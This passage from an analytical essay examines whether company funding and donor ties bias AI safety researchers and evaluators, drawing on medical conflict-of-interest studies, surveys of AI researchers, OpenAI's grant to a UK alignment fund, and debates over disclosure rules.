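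Other counts allow only a rough guess at how many safety researchers have company ties. Many safety researchers study language models, a field where company authors are common. They also need access to models, which gives them a reason to work with companies. But public bodies and non-profits fund far more AI papers than companies do. Probably a minority of academic safety researchers have a current company grant, while a much larger share, perhaps most at elite universities, have had some tie during their careers.

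How many experts a panel would exclude for conflicts of interest depends on whether it counts past ties as well as current ones. At least 14 of the 49 AI ethics authors in the Grey Hoodie sample had no direct company funding on record, so a panel that barred only people with such funding could have found members among them. If it had barred anyone with any past tie, it would have had one certain candidate, and at most 17 if none of the unknown cases had ties. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties may therefore have been right that independent academics are easy to find if "independent" means having no company money now, but it was probably wrong, at least for elite computer science departments, if a student internship counts as a tie.

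A proper count would take little work compared with the studies of whole conferences. Roytburg and Miller found 1,233 authors who had at least two papers and wrote only on safety. Researchers could draw a random sample of 400 from those who work at universities and ask each about grants, free computing power, past jobs and shares. If everyone answered, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Some would not answer, perhaps especially those with the most to declare, so researchers would still need to check CVs and award lists.

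### Whether a tie is a bias

One objection to these counts is that having a tie does not make someone biased, and the people who did the counting mostly agree. Abdalla and Abdalla, for instance, worry that repeated, friendly contact with companies leads academics to absorb the companies' view of what the problems are. They do not claim that a graduate fellowship consciously biases a professor ten years later.

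Coakley and colleagues found some evidence that company authors do not make papers harder to check. They compared papers with company authors to purely academic papers on whether they shared their code and data and described their experiments properly, with a separate comparison for each conference, year and type of information. Papers with company authors did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be chance. Academic papers were ahead until 2017, and papers with company authors have been ahead since. But readers cannot tell from good documentation whether the authors avoided a more awkward experiment.

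The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich made a stronger version of the objection in a comment on Princeton CITP's article. He saw no evidence that companies control the research agenda, and suggested that academics may instead set the agenda in company laboratories, because companies have hired so many professors. On many technical questions, such as how to make AI systems more reliable, universities, companies and governments want the same answers. Dietterich added that conferences he had helped to run covered their core costs from registration fees and could survive without sponsors.

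He made an exception for research on who gains and loses power from AI, where he thought academics must act as a counterweight to companies' pursuit of profit. Much safety research seems to fall only partly within this exception. A company and the public both want a model that follows instructions reliably, but they may want different answers about whether it is safe enough to sell. Ties to the company matter more for research on whether the model is safe enough to sell, but the counts do not separate that research from work on reliability.

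The number of academics with ties matters even if all of them are honest, because companies can bias a field by choosing which honest researchers to support. The number also determines how often people will be wrong when they assume a professor is independent. The objection is a good reason not to treat 49% or 84% as the share of academics who are biased, but it doesn't justify leaving the ties undisclosed.

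Bosten and Kleinberg noted in 2025 that the association behind the main language-technology conferences did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and proposed a simple statement or checkbox. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a more detailed checklist. It covers current and past funding, free computing power or model access, jobs, shares and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models, whether or not the authors believe that these affected the research. According to the completed form, one author works for the bank NatWest, which had no role in the study, and a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models. A reader can quickly judge from these details that neither matters much, whereas the counts of professors with ties don't include enough detail to judge how much each tie matters.

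## Whether independent researchers reach different conclusions

If company ties bias advice, advisers who have them should reach different conclusions from advisers who don't. Models of biased testimony and industrial selection predict such a gap, but measuring it requires data on real votes, papers or opinions. The best evidence comes from medicine, where many experts judge the same products and declare who pays them. In AI, researchers have compared universities and companies on what they study and what their staff believe. A search found no study of whether university and company researchers reach different verdicts on the same AI model.

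### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts, which regularly include academics, to vote on questions about new drugs. The EU's scientific panel similarly votes on whether to raise an alert about an AI model. Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of 1,379 FDA committee members with the financial interests they reported. The data cover 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

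Members with a financial tie to the drug's sponsor but not to its competitors were more likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If members with no ties favoured the sponsor half the time, members tied only to the sponsor would do so about 60% of the time. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, or 54% in the same example, and chance could easily explain a difference that small.

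Pham-Kanter concluded that members with exclusive ties show a bias and members with wider ties do not. But the odds ratio for members with wider ties could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8, so they may be just as biased as those with exclusive ties.

Someone paid by both a company and its rival has little reason to favour one over the other. An AI expert with grants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore judge one company's model fairly, though perhaps not a proposal to regulate all three.

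The kind of tie seems to matter more than the number. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97, which would raise a 50% chance of a favourable vote to 83%. The plausible range is wide, from about 1.6 to 15, which suggests that few members were in this position. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote favourably, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). But Pham-Kanter later told a conference that members who did research for several competing companies voted no differently from members with no ties, according to the medical news outlet AJMC.

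The EU's rules for its AI panel only partly fit this pattern, because they let members keep large shareholdings. In the FDA data, large shareholdings look more like advisory board seats than grants.

A ten-point difference in how some members vote will seldom change a committee's decision, because at the typical FDA meeting only about 13% of those present had a reported conflict, or one or two people on a committee of 12. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes an exception, in which a committee reviewed whether three cancer drugs should keep some of their approved uses. Members the FDA had allowed to take part despite a conflict voted for the drugs more than three quarters of the time, and the others two thirds of the time. Without the members with conflicts, one of the six outcomes would have been different.

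Two earlier, smaller studies of FDA committees found no significant link between members' financial ties and their votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. They found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings, where speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

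That contrast may arise because the FDA picks the committee members, while a company can help a satisfied patient or a friendly doctor to come and speak. A company can also invite experts who already admire its drug onto its advisory board. Excluding these experts from the committee would then remove the drug's admirers but not its critics, so the committee could be less favourable to the drug than the profession as a whole.

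### Experts who read the same research

Much official advice on AI consists of summaries of other people's research, such as the reports of the UN's AI panel. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) studied 106 such summaries, all reviews of research on passive smoking published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality and conclusions of the reviews without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing.

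Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, only industry affiliation predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If 10% of the reviews by other authors found no harm, that ratio would mean about 91% of the reviews by affiliated authors did. The estimate is very imprecise, but even the bottom of its range, 16.4, would mean 65% did.

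Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews on passive smoking is stronger evidence of slanted judgement than most comparisons, because all the authors could read the same published studies. Neither secret company data nor a difference in topic can explain why their conclusions differed. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had taken industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities, so some may have been invited because they already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. This makes little difference to a reader, because an author's ties predicted the conclusion either way.

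A gap this large is unlikely in AI safety. Tobacco companies faced ruin if the public accepted the evidence, and they worked for decades to obscure it, whereas an AI company can usually fix a fault in a model and keep selling it.

Gaps in ordinary medical advice are much smaller. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of four kinds of document that recommend drugs or devices. The table shows how many times as often authors or committees with financial conflicts made a favourable recommendation as those without.

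| Type of advice | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Reviews of research | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

All four ratios point in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone. The combined figure is significant, although Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to calculate it only after seeing the data. They also warn that 15 of their 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they covered. The ratio for opinion pieces is the highest and the least certain. If it is accurate, readers have most reason to check an author's ties when the author is arguing a case, as academics often do in newspapers.

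One of the studies looked at professional interests instead of money. Breast cancer guidelines were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening if their authors included radiologists, the doctors who read the scans. The study covered only 12 guidelines, so the difference could be due to chance. But the estimate is higher than the combined estimate for financial conflicts, so professional interests may matter as much as money.

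### Company-sponsored studies

The largest body of evidence concerns research rather than advice. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

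Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of company-sponsored ones would. Standard checks of research methods could not explain the gap, and the company-sponsored studies were better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment.

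The evidence is thinnest on whether company-sponsored studies understate harm, the question closest to AI safety. Only four of the papers had usable figures on harms. Their combined ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-sponsored studies could have been much more or much less reassuring than others.

Some of the bias seems to enter when authors describe their results. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, and found that the drugs looked more effective in studies without company money. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies drew a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28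 others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Someone reading an AI company's safety report can guard against this bias by comparing the summary with the test results.

Involving outsiders may make trial results slightly less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. They did so in 91% of trials with an industry employee among the authors and 79% of those without one. However, companies may bring in partners when they are less sure of a product, in which case the partners would not be the reason for the less favourable results.

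Lisa Bero, who worked on the passive smoking study and both Cochrane reviews by Lundh and Nejstgaard, said that the 2017 review gave "definitive evidence" that company funding biases drug studies (Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017)). Her claim goes further than the review's grades, which were "moderate" for evidence on whether products work and "low" for evidence on conclusions. Company-funded and independent studies certainly differ, but some of the difference may come from companies sponsoring trials of products they expect to succeed.

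Drug research suits this method unusually well. Most trials declare their funding, and trials of the same type of drug tend to be similar, so analysts can group them by funding source and compare the results. AI safety research lacks such a set of similar studies. Two groups that test a model for dangerous abilities may use different questions, model versions and definitions of danger.

### What universities and companies study in AI safety

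The best comparison of published AI safety work, by Strauss and colleagues, covers the topics of papers from six American universities and five companies. They drew the safety papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published from January 2020 to March 2025. An AI model used titles and abstracts to class 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

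Strauss and colleagues found that safety overall made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), after dividing credit for joint papers among their authors' institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did.

The companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently because of their race or income. The companies paid little attention to policy, the effects of products already in use, or the safety of AI agents. The data end before OpenAI's incidents with its agents in 2026, so that last gap may have closed since.

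Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not only those on safety, for words connected with eight areas they consider high-risk. Matching papers made up 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. The table gives their counts as papers per 1,000.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
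| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The figures support a narrower claim than Strauss and colleagues' statement that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The universities' lead comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance, and the companies' share was slightly higher for the other five areas combined. The companies wrote about false statements and coding errors twice as often as the universities, perhaps because such mistakes annoy paying customers. Both groups published very little on persuasion and flattery, which might keep customers using a product.

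Even the lead in medicine and finance is hard to interpret. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research. The rest could include any paper about using a language model in a hospital or a bank, and universities have medical and business schools that write such papers. Misinformation is the most convincing example of a risk that the companies neglected.

The count also excludes system cards, the documents in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model, and it cannot include safety research that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may have been withholding work for competitive reasons. A company's staff may therefore be studying topics that do not appear in its papers.

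Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives, since research on a product's harms could help someone sue its maker. They also blame a philosophy that prioritises unlikely but catastrophic risks, which they trace through the companies to academic centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If they are right about the philosophy, some academics with no company money chose the same topics as the companies because they shared the companies' views.

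Differences in findings and differences in topic raise separate problems. If a professor and a company scientist test the same model and only one of them calls it safe, a minister has to decide whom to believe. When the professor studies misinformation and the scientist studies whether models obey instructions, both may be right, but a minister who hears only from the scientist will not learn that misinformation is a problem. In that case, independence matters because it brings in neglected subjects, and the minister needn't assume that the company scientist's results are wrong.

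### What researchers in universities and companies believe

Surveys come closer to comparing conclusions, because researchers with different employers answer the same questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that invited almost 100,000 AI preprint authors to take part in June and July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector.

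Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as the simple claim about independence predicts. But similar numbers in each sector thought that most people don't understand the potential risks. Survey respondents also named the one thing about AI that most worried them, and the team sorted the answers into 51 categories. Company researchers mentioned hype (7% vs. 4%) and job losses (9% vs. 7%) more often than university researchers did, and the environment less often (0% vs. 2%).

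The results on hype and jobs are not what we would expect if company staff played down problems with their industry. But hype can mean either exaggerated promises or exaggerated warnings, so some of those worried about it may have been complaining about safety researchers. With so many categories, two or three differences would also look significant by chance. O'Donovan and colleagues report a very small p-value for the results on hype and the environment, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. However, they give exactly the same value for both results and for an unrelated comparison, so at least one may be a mistake.

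Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to other questions. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, as their greatest worry, and O'Donovan and colleagues list no difference between the sectors on this. They also report that answers on training data did not vary significantly by sector, although Tech Brew (2025) reported that people in industry were keener than academics to let AI companies train models on any public data. In the survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from whoever made the material.

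AI researchers differed from the public far more than from one another. Only 9% thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Three quarters of these researchers worked outside companies, so a salary from an AI firm cannot be the main reason for their optimism. They may know more than the public, or people who like AI may be more likely to make a career of it. A government that replaced every company adviser with a professor of AI would still be getting advice from a group more optimistic about AI than the public.

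In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked more directly about catastrophic risk. The 111 respondents, who were academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers, rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows average scores for six of the nine statements. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

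| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
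| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, and neither group was consistently more worried. People in industry were more inclined to say that the risks are overstated, but less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The averages are consistent with groups of only about 55 academics, 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers, so Field would probably have missed a gap of less than a full point between academics and people in industry.

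Even so, the safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than the other academics on whether the risks are overstated, while people in industry scored only 0.3 points higher than those academics. Someone choosing an adviser may therefore learn more about a researcher's likely opinion from their subject than from their employer. Field did not separate safety researchers at universities from those elsewhere, so the survey does not show how academic safety researchers compare with those at AI companies. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and they may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

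Field suggests that other experts worry less partly because they don't know the research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and worried people have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect on respondents' opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of Field's explanation, but the result doesn't support it.

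### Why people with different employers might disagree

If future surveys find that company researchers worry less than professors, that wouldn't necessarily mean the companies had changed anyone's mind, because people choose employers partly based on their own views. Imagine 100 worried researchers and 100 relaxed ones. If 60 of the worried and 40 of the relaxed take university jobs and the rest join companies, 60% of the university researchers will be worried, compared with 40% of those at companies, without anyone changing their opinion. The sorting could also go the other way, since someone very worried about advanced models may want to work where people build them.

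Employees and academics could also reach different conclusions because employees have information that outsiders lack. Strauss and colleagues list records of how customers use a model, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. An employee who has seen all this may have good reasons to be less worried than a professor, or more worried, and the difference would not be evidence of bias either way. The passive smoking reviews largely avoid this problem because the evidence was public, but research on an unreleased model cannot avoid it.

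Researchers could avoid both problems by asking questions with known answers. They could build a set of models, hide a dangerous behaviour in some of them, and give assessors from universities and companies the same access to each. If professors caught 75% of the dangerous models and company staff caught 50%, as in the earlier Bayesian example, about 60 verdicts on dangerous models from each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. However, the assessors would have no stake in models built for a test, so the results would measure skill and habits of judgement better than the effect of a company salary.

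Researchers who change jobs could help show whether a company salary affects their views. Someone who joins an AI company gains both inside knowledge and a financial interest, so a change of opinion on arrival could come from either. If they later return to a university, they keep most of the knowledge but give up the salary. If researchers become less worried when they join and stay that way after they leave, knowledge is the more likely cause, provided they have sold their shares. If the worry returns once the salary stops, the company's money probably influenced their views. The surveys by Field and by O'Donovan and colleagues cannot settle this because they asked each person about their employer only once.

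## Cases of company money, donors and overlapping roles

Individual cases can give some detail about how company money reaches a particular academic and what stops the company from steering the work. Comparisons of large groups leave this out.

In an early case, Facebook announced in January 2019 that it would give the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for a new institute on the ethics of AI. Critics suspected the company of buying a reputation for ethics while it was in trouble over its handling of users' data. The university replied that the gift came without conditions. That made it harder for Facebook to dictate results, but industrial selection doesn't require a company to dictate anything, and Facebook had already chosen which university to support. An institute that hopes for a second gift also has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, even if the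 first came without conditions.

### OpenAI's money in a British government fund

In February 2026 OpenAI committed the same sum, $7.5 million, to the Alignment Project, under an arrangement that left it much less choice. The UK AI Security Institute runs the project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

The institute had launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon. About £5.6 million from OpenAI and new contributions from Microsoft and others raised the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI therefore provided about a fifth of the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no amounts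 for Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon, so the companies' combined share can't be calculated from it.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute described the selection process in its announcement and in an earlier guide for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025):

1. Research sponsors from the institute reviewed short proposals, and 101 teams made the shortlist.
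2. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor to improve its plan and budget.
3. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. The sponsors could not take part, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to improve.
4. A board made the final decisions, and 60 projects received grants.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence this process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. The timing makes this believable. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's grant became public, so few applicants can have written their proposals to please OpenAI as a funder. Applicants may have had Anthropic or Amazon in mind, since both had backed the fund from the start.

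The rules left other funders some room for influence. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that certain unnamed funders might apply additional scoring methods, and that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the source of its money. That warning may have been mainly for start-ups, which could receive venture capital through the fund, since the institute expected standard grant rules to apply in general. But a university researcher whose funder can restrict publication is not fully independent. The institute could show whether any of the 60 grants allow such restrictions by publishing their terms.

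OpenAI had little need to influence which projects were chosen, because it could choose which fund to support. Companies and the public both want alignment research to succeed, and AI companies' own safety papers already concentrate on it. The fund accepted work on governance and policy if it fitted the research priorities, but an academic who wanted to study the political power of AI companies would probably have had to find funding elsewhere. If companies help to pay for alignment research and nobody pays for other work, academics will move towards alignment even if every grant goes to the best proposal.

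In OpenAI's defence, the fund already existed, and the company's money paid for extra projects without displacing any. OpenAI also argues that the field needs outside teams to test different assumptions, in case today's dominant methods fail. At least one grant went to such a team, LawZero, a non-profit developing an AI system with a component trained to have as little agency as possible, whereas OpenAI sells agents.

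Pooling the money also makes each researcher less dependent on the company. If the fund divided its £27 million evenly among the 60 projects, each would get £450,000, of which about £93,000 would come from OpenAI. The grantees include economists at Yale and MIT, who did not have to ask OpenAI for anything. OpenAI could not easily punish one team for an awkward finding, although it could stop contributing to the fund. Anyone counting academics who receive company money would still have to decide whether to include these economists.

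The institute may have more reason than the grantees to worry about keeping OpenAI's goodwill. It tests OpenAI's models, has no legal right to see them before release, and now raises money from the company. The money goes to outside researchers and not to the institute's testers, but if the institute wants OpenAI to contribute to later rounds, it has one more reason to avoid a quarrel.

### The philosophers' letter

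Disclosure is a safeguard that takes less time and staff than setting up a government fund. In July 2026, the philosophers Cailin O'Connor, who also worked on the models of industrial distraction, and Craig Callender wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose relevant ties to industry. O'Connor told the journal *Science* that connections between philosophy and industry had grown greatly in five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

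About 170 people had signed by the time O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. Technology companies now support research on AI ethics through laboratories, centres, fellowships and consulting. Philosophers have almost no norms for disclosing such support, largely because little private money used to reach them. O'Connor and Callender claimed only that companies had an interest in the conclusions of AI ethics, not that they had captured the field.

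In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a reply to the letter, the philosopher Victor Kumar (2026) argues that it matters who pays a philosopher, even though readers can check an argument for themselves in a way they cannot check a drug trial. Kumar points out that a funded philosopher might answer weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, or might never raise a question that is awkward for the funder. A company can also pick out philosophers who sincerely hold convenient views, for example that life without work could still be meaningful.

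Kumar is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no money from AI companies. He supports disclosing industry funding but thinks the letter goes too far in asking authors to disclose close personal relationships with company employees and to add disclosures to papers they have already published.

Even people who liked the idea disagreed about what to disclose. The philosopher Patrick Lin signed the letter despite having ties of the kind it describes, but doubted that anyone could work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. O'Connor replied that disclosure policies typically cover travel. Lin answered that the policies of *Science* and *Nature* do not mention it, though *Science*'s policy covers relevant political and religious beliefs. Callender thought each field would have to keep adjusting its rules, and gave the example of lavish conferences in Hawaii open only to people who had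 never advocated regulating AI.

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked what would come next. Callender answered that the letter called for transparency, not for cutting ties. A measure can be stronger than disclosure without being a ban. The University of California, for instance, can accept tobacco money only after a special review.

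### What academics gain from criticising AI

Kumar mainly objects that the letter concentrates on the smaller problem. He argues that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, partly because criticism helps academic careers. Journals are more likely to publish an article that criticizes AI than one that praises it, and philosophers win grants by describing ethical problems that need more research. Professors also have grievances, since students now hand in AI-written essays and cheap machine expertise could lower the status of human experts. Kumar cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking professors about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

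Kumar adds that charitable foundations also steer research. He gives the example of the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities and decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. According to a report in *The Atlantic* that he cites, academics had twisted their research to fit that priority. Kumar discloses that the John Templeton Foundation, another large private funder, supported his own essay.

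If Kumar is right about careers, a professor with no company ties may still have a reason to raise alarm. The academic in the earlier Bayesian example warned about 75% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones. If career rewards raised these figures to 90% and 50%, a listener who was 30% confident that a model was dangerous would be 44% confident after a warning, instead of 56%. A reassurance would raise the listener's confidence that the model was safe to 92%, instead of 87.5%, because it would go against the academic's interest.

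The evidence for this incentive is thin. Kumar does not count the critical papers, and he concedes that the amount of criticism may be right if AI is harmful enough. Careers in AI research don't generally seem to make people alarmed, since only 9% of AI researchers in a large survey thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Academic safety researchers may be closer to the philosophers, though, because they would have much less left to study if they concluded that AI posed no serious risk.

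Callender replied that even if most of the literature is critical, a funded minority can mislead people. Public bodies and non-profits paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry's strategy still worked. The physicist Fred Singer and a handful of others greatly strengthened climate change denial. Congressional hearings, local commissions and journalists can give a few industry-funded papers influence far out of proportion to their number.

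Kumar answered that this addressed only his point about the number of papers, and that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than company money does. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different audiences. A philosopher who reads widely in AI ethics will find plenty of criticism of AI, regardless of who funds the papers that don't criticize it. A legislator who hears two witnesses may not know that one of them represents a small minority, as in the simulations where a propagandist misled policymakers while the scientists reached the truth. Knowing about a witness's grant and career incentives would help the legislator, but the journals' disclosure rules would mainly reveal the grant.

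Kumar also doubts that disclosure will work, and experiments in which it made advice worse give him some support. He expects its failure to lead to harsher demands. He asks why the letter's supporters would settle for a line in the endnotes if AI companies really resemble tobacco companies. He fears that journals might ban funded authors, or that colleagues might shun them. Callender's answer to Greco suggests that the two people who wrote the letter don't want this, but they cannot speak for everyone who signed. The letter has had a modest practical result so far, a promise from an editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* to consider it before the journal reopened for submissions the following month.

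### Charities with money from AI

A rule that covered only money from companies would miss grants from charities whose donors made their money from AI. An academic with such a grant can truthfully report having no company funding. One of the Alignment Project's backers is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The UN's AI panel also has a donor with technology wealth.

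In November 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the count of company ties in social media research, made this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations that test AI models. Transluce's *Governance* states that the non-profit founded and chairs the forum. Most of the members are not universities, but they do much the same work as academic safety researchers and share some of their donors.

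In September, the AI Evaluator Forum set out its own terms for independence in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they let in, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Evaluators must also disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a similar condition, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

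These conditions deal mainly with the evaluator's own relationship with the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a longer chain in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the co-founder of one forum member, Guidelight, had earlier worked for OpenAI, for a charity in the effective altruism movement and for a Georgetown University centre funded by the movement's donors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on grants from a charity with oil money.

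For a donor to influence a safety test in this way, the donor must care about the company's share price, the charity must care what the donor wants, and the evaluator must want another grant. Any of these conditions could fail, so the tie is weaker than a direct grant. But a donor can also shape the field through industrial selection.

Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That stops the donor from profiting personally but may pass the conflict to the charity. If a charity holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and funds a safety report that cuts their value by a tenth, it loses $100 million that it could have given away. The charity would remove this conflict by selling the shares.

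The comparison with oil is imperfect, because many of these donors fund the evaluators out of concern about AI disasters and might prefer alarm to reassurance. But Bak-Coleman's argument applies whatever the direction of any bias, because he is concerned with whether the public can reasonably see the evaluators as independent. He takes his test from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

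In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought safety and benchmarking groups were too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

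METR has said it takes no funding from the companies that build the most advanced models, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the field has always been small and close-knit, and former company staff are well suited to testing models. These are reasonable answers to the charge of direct dependence, but they came before Bak-Coleman's posts and do not cover donors who own AI shares.

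Excluding everyone with such donors would also mean losing tests that charities pay for, and the public would have to rely even more on companies' own tests unless governments paid for replacements. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards, traced 519 tests to the organisations that ran them and found that the developers ran 68%. A few charities, companies and governments paid for most of the outside work, and some of the outside evaluators had received money from the developers whose models they tested.

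### Gaps in the evaluators' own rules

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation that the forum had published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) responds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* by describing an imaginary evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and founds a testing organisation with money from their father's charity. The father is also an investor in the company. During a test, the company offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

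The table compares AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman describes it, with how other bodies treat similar ties.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Another body's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consultancy | The checklist asks only about current work for the developer or its direct competitors | *PNAS* authors must disclose interests from the past four years |
| Talks about a future job | No specific question | US government employees must generally stop working on matters that affect the prospective employer |
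| Rival company's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure, but no explicit ban on control by a rival | Members of American heart guideline panels may join the discussion but not vote on affected recommendations |

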